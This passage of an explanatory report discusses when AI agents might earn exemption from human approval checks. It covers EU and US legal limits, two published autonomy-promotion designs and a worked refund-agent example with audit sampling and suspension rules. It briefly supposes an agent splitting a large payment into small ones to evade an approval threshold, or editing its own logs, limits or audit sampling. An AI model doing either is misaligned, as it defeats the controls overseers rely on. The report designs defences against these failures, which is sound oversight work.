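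A company cannot waive Article 22 because the right it grants belongs to the person affected. The European Commission has proposed changing the article, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found that member states' first compromise text had apparently dropped the change. Member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing article continues to apply.

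Some US states reserve particular decisions for clinicians. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that judgement, however good the insurer's record. Illinois has banned AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care.

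### What a regulator can waive

A regulator can lift a duty only if the legislature has given it that power, and only for rules the regulator controls. That is why Utah's waiver for Doctronic did not change federal law.

The AI Act's nearest equivalent is the European Commission's new power to exempt AI in regulated products from some of the Act's requirements, possibly including Article 14 on human oversight, where other EU product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify these exemptions by August 2027. This is more like excusing a whole class of ships than granting a pilotage exemption certificate (PEC), because the exemptions don't depend on an individual system's record.

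Each EU country should also have at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2027, where companies can test AI under official supervision. A company that follows its agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not face fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any harm to others.

| Check | Who can lift it | Can a good record lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's own approval rule | The firm | Yes |
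| Article 14 oversight | EU lawmakers, or the Commission for some products | No |
| Article 22 protection | Lawmakers, or partly the person affected | No |
| A clinician's decision under state law | The legislature, or a regulator it has empowered | Only if the regulator accepts the record as evidence |

For now, then, earned exemption is mainly an option for checks that companies impose on themselves. Two published designs suggest how it could work.

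### Promotion one skill at a time

Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, published *The Digital Apprentice* in June 2026. Their design gives an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill, so an agent could act alone on refunds while a person still approved its replies to complaints. Each skill has four levels:

1. The agent only observes people at work.
2. It writes drafts in isolation, and a person reviews all of them.
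3. It prepares real actions, and a person approves each one before it has any outside effect.
4. It acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

To move from the first level to the second, a skill needs only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. After that, the system divides the agent's work into successive blocks of equal size and calculates the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs in a block that a person had to correct. It promotes the skill only if all of these hold:

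ρ(latest block) < ρ(three blocks earlier)

ρ(latest block) ≤ τ, a fixed limit

a large enough share of outputs passes a quality score, if a validated scorer exists

a person has authorised the promotion

Suppose the limit is 3% and a person corrects 4, 3, 2 and then 1 of the outputs in four blocks of 50. The correction rate has fallen from 8% to 2%, so the skill meets the first two conditions. The system lowers the skill's level without a human decision if the correction rate rises above a second limit, or if new cases look too different from familiar ones. To regain the level, the skill must meet all the conditions again, including a new authorisation.

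Read literally, the formula's requirement to improve would prevent it from ever promoting an agent that never needs correcting, because that agent's correction rate cannot be lower than it was three blocks earlier. An agent with a steady 2% correction rate would meet the requirement in only about 35% of blocks of 50, and only by chance. The second condition alone would be a better test, with blocks large enough that chance has little effect on the result.

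Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. They recommend monitoring reviewers and occasionally planting errors, but the formula does not include how many errors the reviewer catches. They also give no values for the limits or the block size, and do not require whoever authorises a promotion to be independent of the team that benefits.

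Their experiment measured the quality of text and did not test promotion, so it does not show whether the promotion rule picks agents that are safe to leave unchecked. It used 40 to 60 prompts for each method, and a second AI model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had learned how a professional works. It fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, and returned to 0.957 after the system switched methods.

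### Certificates from a third party

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and co-authors propose a certificate that states the highest level of autonomy an agent may have, on a scale from the user as operator to the user as observer. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions and tools in one environment. A government agency, a non-profit or a company could issue the certificates.

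The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent operates at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests. If the agent passed, it would receive a certificate with technical details attached, so that other developers and agents could read it. A change to the agent or its environment could invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to apply again, though a minor update might get a quicker review.

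Feng and co-authors suggest finding an agent's level by first running it on a set of tasks with no human help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it gets the highest level. If it doesn't, a person gives it approvals, then advice, then more active help in later rounds, until it succeeds. Its level depends on how much help it needed.

This test might not distinguish caution from incompetence. An agent that stops to ask for approval would fail the first round, and so would one that goes ahead and gets the answer wrong. Both might succeed once a person was there to approve or reject their actions, and they would then get the same level, even though the second agent is dangerous because it does not ask.

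A PEC lifts a legal duty, whereas an agent's certificate would only set a level above which the agent should not run. A company would still have to decide whether its own work was safe at that level.

| | *The Digital Apprentice* | Autonomy certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | One skill of one agent | One version of an agent in one environment |
| Who decides | A person, with no rule about which one | A third party |
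| Evidence | Corrections during real work | The developer's case and private tests |
| How it ends | Automatic demotion | A change to the agent or its environment |
| Left open | All the limits and the block size | Pass marks, expiry dates, fees and how to revoke a certificate |

The designs complement each other. The second has the independent judge that the first lacks, but it needs something like the first's way to withdraw autonomy, because it cannot revoke the certificate of an unchanged agent that starts to fail.

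### A refund agent, from application to certificate

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to approve customer refunds without a staff member's check. All figures here are assumptions. The agent approves 1,000 refunds a week, averaging €30 each, and the shop never recovers money it refunds by mistake. A staff check costs €1, so checking every refund would cost €52,000 a year.

The head of customer service applies for the exemption, since their department would save most of that money. The finance director decides, using a report from the internal auditor. Nobody outside the shop needs to approve it, because a wrong refund costs only the shop money.

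If the agent could also refuse refunds, its mistakes could cost customers money, so it can only approve a request or pass it to a person. This limit also makes Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions, unlikely to apply.

| Term | What the certificate says |
|---|---|
| Holder | One model version, with its instructions, tools and memory |
| Scope | Refunds up to €50, on orders under 60 days old, to the original payment card |
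| Daily limit | €8,000 in total |
| Outside the scope | Refusals, exceptions to policy and changes to customer accounts |
| Suspended conditions | Staff check every refund during a product recall or if requests double |
| Accepted error rate | 0.5% |
| Later sampling | 10% for three months, then 5% |
| Expiry | One year |

The payment system enforces the money limits. The conditions that suspend the exemption work like the Belgian rule that the holder of a pilotage exemption certificate must take a pilot in fog.

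The agent first replays 10,000 old requests with the payment system disconnected, and staff examine every case where its decision differs from the original one. It then takes an exam of 100 difficult requests written by the fraud team. Some include doctored receipts or hidden instructions, and some have no permitted solution, so the right answer is to stop and ask. The agent fails if it attempts even one payment outside the scope.

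The live trial lasts eight weeks and includes a sale. Staff still check every refund before it goes out. The auditor's team reviews a random sample of 2,000 of the agent's approvals and records its own decision on each before seeing the agent's. The team also gets 30 planted errors, to measure how many it catches.

An agent that met the accepted rate of 0.5% would make about ten errors in 2,000 approvals, so the shop allows up to 15:

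| True error rate | Chance of passing with 15 errors or fewer |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 2% | About 1 in 200,000 |

An agent could avoid errors by sending nearly everything to staff, but then the exemption would save little work and the trial would cover only the easiest cases. The shop therefore also requires the agent to decide at least 80% of the requests within its scope.

### What the errors would cost

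At the accepted error rate, the agent makes five wrong refunds a week. That costs €150 a week, or €7,800 a year. Checking a 5% sample costs another €2,600, so the total is €10,400, compared with €52,000 for checking everything.

At an error rate of 2%, the wrong refunds would cost €31,200 a year, and the exemption would still save money. Full checking becomes cheaper only above about 3.2%, even if staff catch every error. The shop should still stop the agent well below that rate, because a fourfold rise in errors means something has changed, and the rate may keep rising. Customers may have discovered a kind of false claim that works, and if so, more of them will try it.

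### How soon would sampling notice?

The auditor's team counts errors in successive blocks of 400 sampled refunds and suspends the exemption at the fifth error in any block. A block contains an average of two errors at the accepted error rate of 0.5%, and eight at a rate of 2%.

If the error rate rises to 2% at the start of a block, there is a 90% chance that the team will suspend the agent within that block. On average this takes about 270 sampled refunds. The time depends on how many the team checks each week:

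| Share sampled | Cost a year | Average time to suspension | Extra loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €1,040 | 13 weeks | €6,000 |
| 5% | €2,600 | 5.4 weeks | €2,400 |
| 10% | €5,200 | 2.7 weeks | €1,200 |
| 20% | €10,400 | 1.3 weeks | €600 |

Moving from 5% to 10% costs €2,600 more a year and saves €1,200 each time the error rate jumps, so it saves money only if the rate jumps more than twice a year. Jumps that frequent are plausible in the first few months, when the agent is first working without a check, but 5% is enough after that.

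These times assume the team catches every error in its sample. If it catches only 80%, the average wait at 5% grows from 5.4 weeks to about 7.5. The team should therefore keep getting planted errors after the exemption begins.

The rule will also occasionally suspend a good agent. At a steady error rate of 0.5%, about one block in 19 contains five errors by chance, so with 5% sampling a false alarm occurs about every three years. Each one costs the shop little, since it only has to pay staff to check refunds for a few weeks.

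Sampling would be too slow to stop organised fraud, but the daily limit would help. If a gang submitted 100 false claims a day for €30 each and the agent approved them all, the daily total would rise from €6,000 to €9,000. The payment system would stop at €8,000 on the first day. A gang that submitted only ten a day would stay under the limit, and the shop would have to rely on sampling to catch it.

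### Suspension, requalification and updates

The AI Act offers a useful model for the other grounds for suspension. The EU's AI Office can close some investigations if a company makes binding commitments to comply. It can reopen the case if the facts have materially changed, if the company breaks its commitments, or if it gave incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

The shop could adapt all of these. It would suspend the exemption if somebody changed the agent without permission, if the application turned out to be misleading, or if the agent tried to pay outside its scope, even if the payment system blocked the attempt. It would also do so if the auditor's team missed too many planted errors, because nobody would then know the agent's error rate.

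Any supervisor can suspend the agent at once, but only the finance director can restore the exemption. Staff go back to checking every refund while the auditor looks for the cause. The shop has four weeks, as a British harbour authority normally does, to restore, narrow or revoke the exemption.

How the agent requalifies depends on what went wrong. If the cause was outside the agent, such as an outdated returns policy, the shop can correct it, replay the affected cases and restore the exemption. If the fault was in the agent, it needs 1,000 new reviewed approvals with at most eight errors. This shorter trial is less strict, since an agent with a 1% error rate has a 33% chance of passing. After a revocation, the agent must repeat the full trial of 2,000 approvals.

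An agent with a 1% error rate would have about a 49% chance of passing the full trial at least once in four attempts. The finance director therefore sees every attempt, including failures, and allows no more than two a year.

Updates follow a plan that the finance director approves in advance, like the change control plans for medical devices:

| Change | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| New wording in its instructions | Replay the 10,000 old requests |
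| New version of the same model | Replay, retake the examination and complete 1,000 reviewed approvals |
| Different model, new tool or higher limit | Apply again from the start |

Managers would probably ask to relax the 60-day rule and the €50 limit first. Raising the limit to €500 would be a bigger change than it might seem. The task would stay the same, but the agent's record contains no refund above €50, and larger refunds would attract different fraudsters.

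### Actions that no record should release

Some actions should always need a person's approval, however well the agent has performed. A reasonable list would include:

- changing the agent's own limits, its logs or the way the auditor chooses the sample
- irreversible actions that could do more damage than the company could repair, such as deleting the only backup of its customer records
- decisions that seriously harm a particular person, such as dismissing an employee or refusing medical care

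An agent that could edit its logs could erase the evidence on which its exemption rests. Weber and Taneja similarly do not let their agents promote themselves. A single failure with the backup would do too much damage, and the company could never collect a long enough record to rule one out. The third group concerns fairness as well as accuracy. A dismissed employee may reasonably want the decision made by someone who can listen, change their mind and answer for it, even if an agent would make fewer mistakes.

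A fixed list also makes it harder for exceptions to build up. Managers who see an agent make thousands of good decisions will find it easy to argue for one more exception. If no track record can change the rule, they don't need to have that argument each time.

The main objection is that a human check may not make these actions safer. A tired reviewer can approve a disastrous deletion as easily as a harmless one, and the company may take fewer other precautions because it believes someone is checking. Feng and co-authors similarly suggest that an agent that needs only one simple approval to do something risky may be almost as risky as an agent that needs none.

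A list based on danger alone would also exclude some of the best uses of AI. Driverless cars constantly make life-and-death decisions, and no person could approve each one in time, yet Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The list should therefore cover only actions that can wait for a person who has enough time and information to make a real decision.

An agent could also get around the list by splitting a large action into small ones. If a shop requires approval for a €10,000 payment, the agent might still be able to make 200 payments of €50 to the same account without approval. The rule has to apply to the combined effect, which is why the refund agent has a daily limit as well as a limit on each refund.

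An action should come off the list if it stops being irreversible, but not because the agent has performed well. For example, if the company starts keeping a second backup that the agent cannot reach, deleting the first is no longer irreversible. The agent would then have to earn exemption for that action in the usual way.
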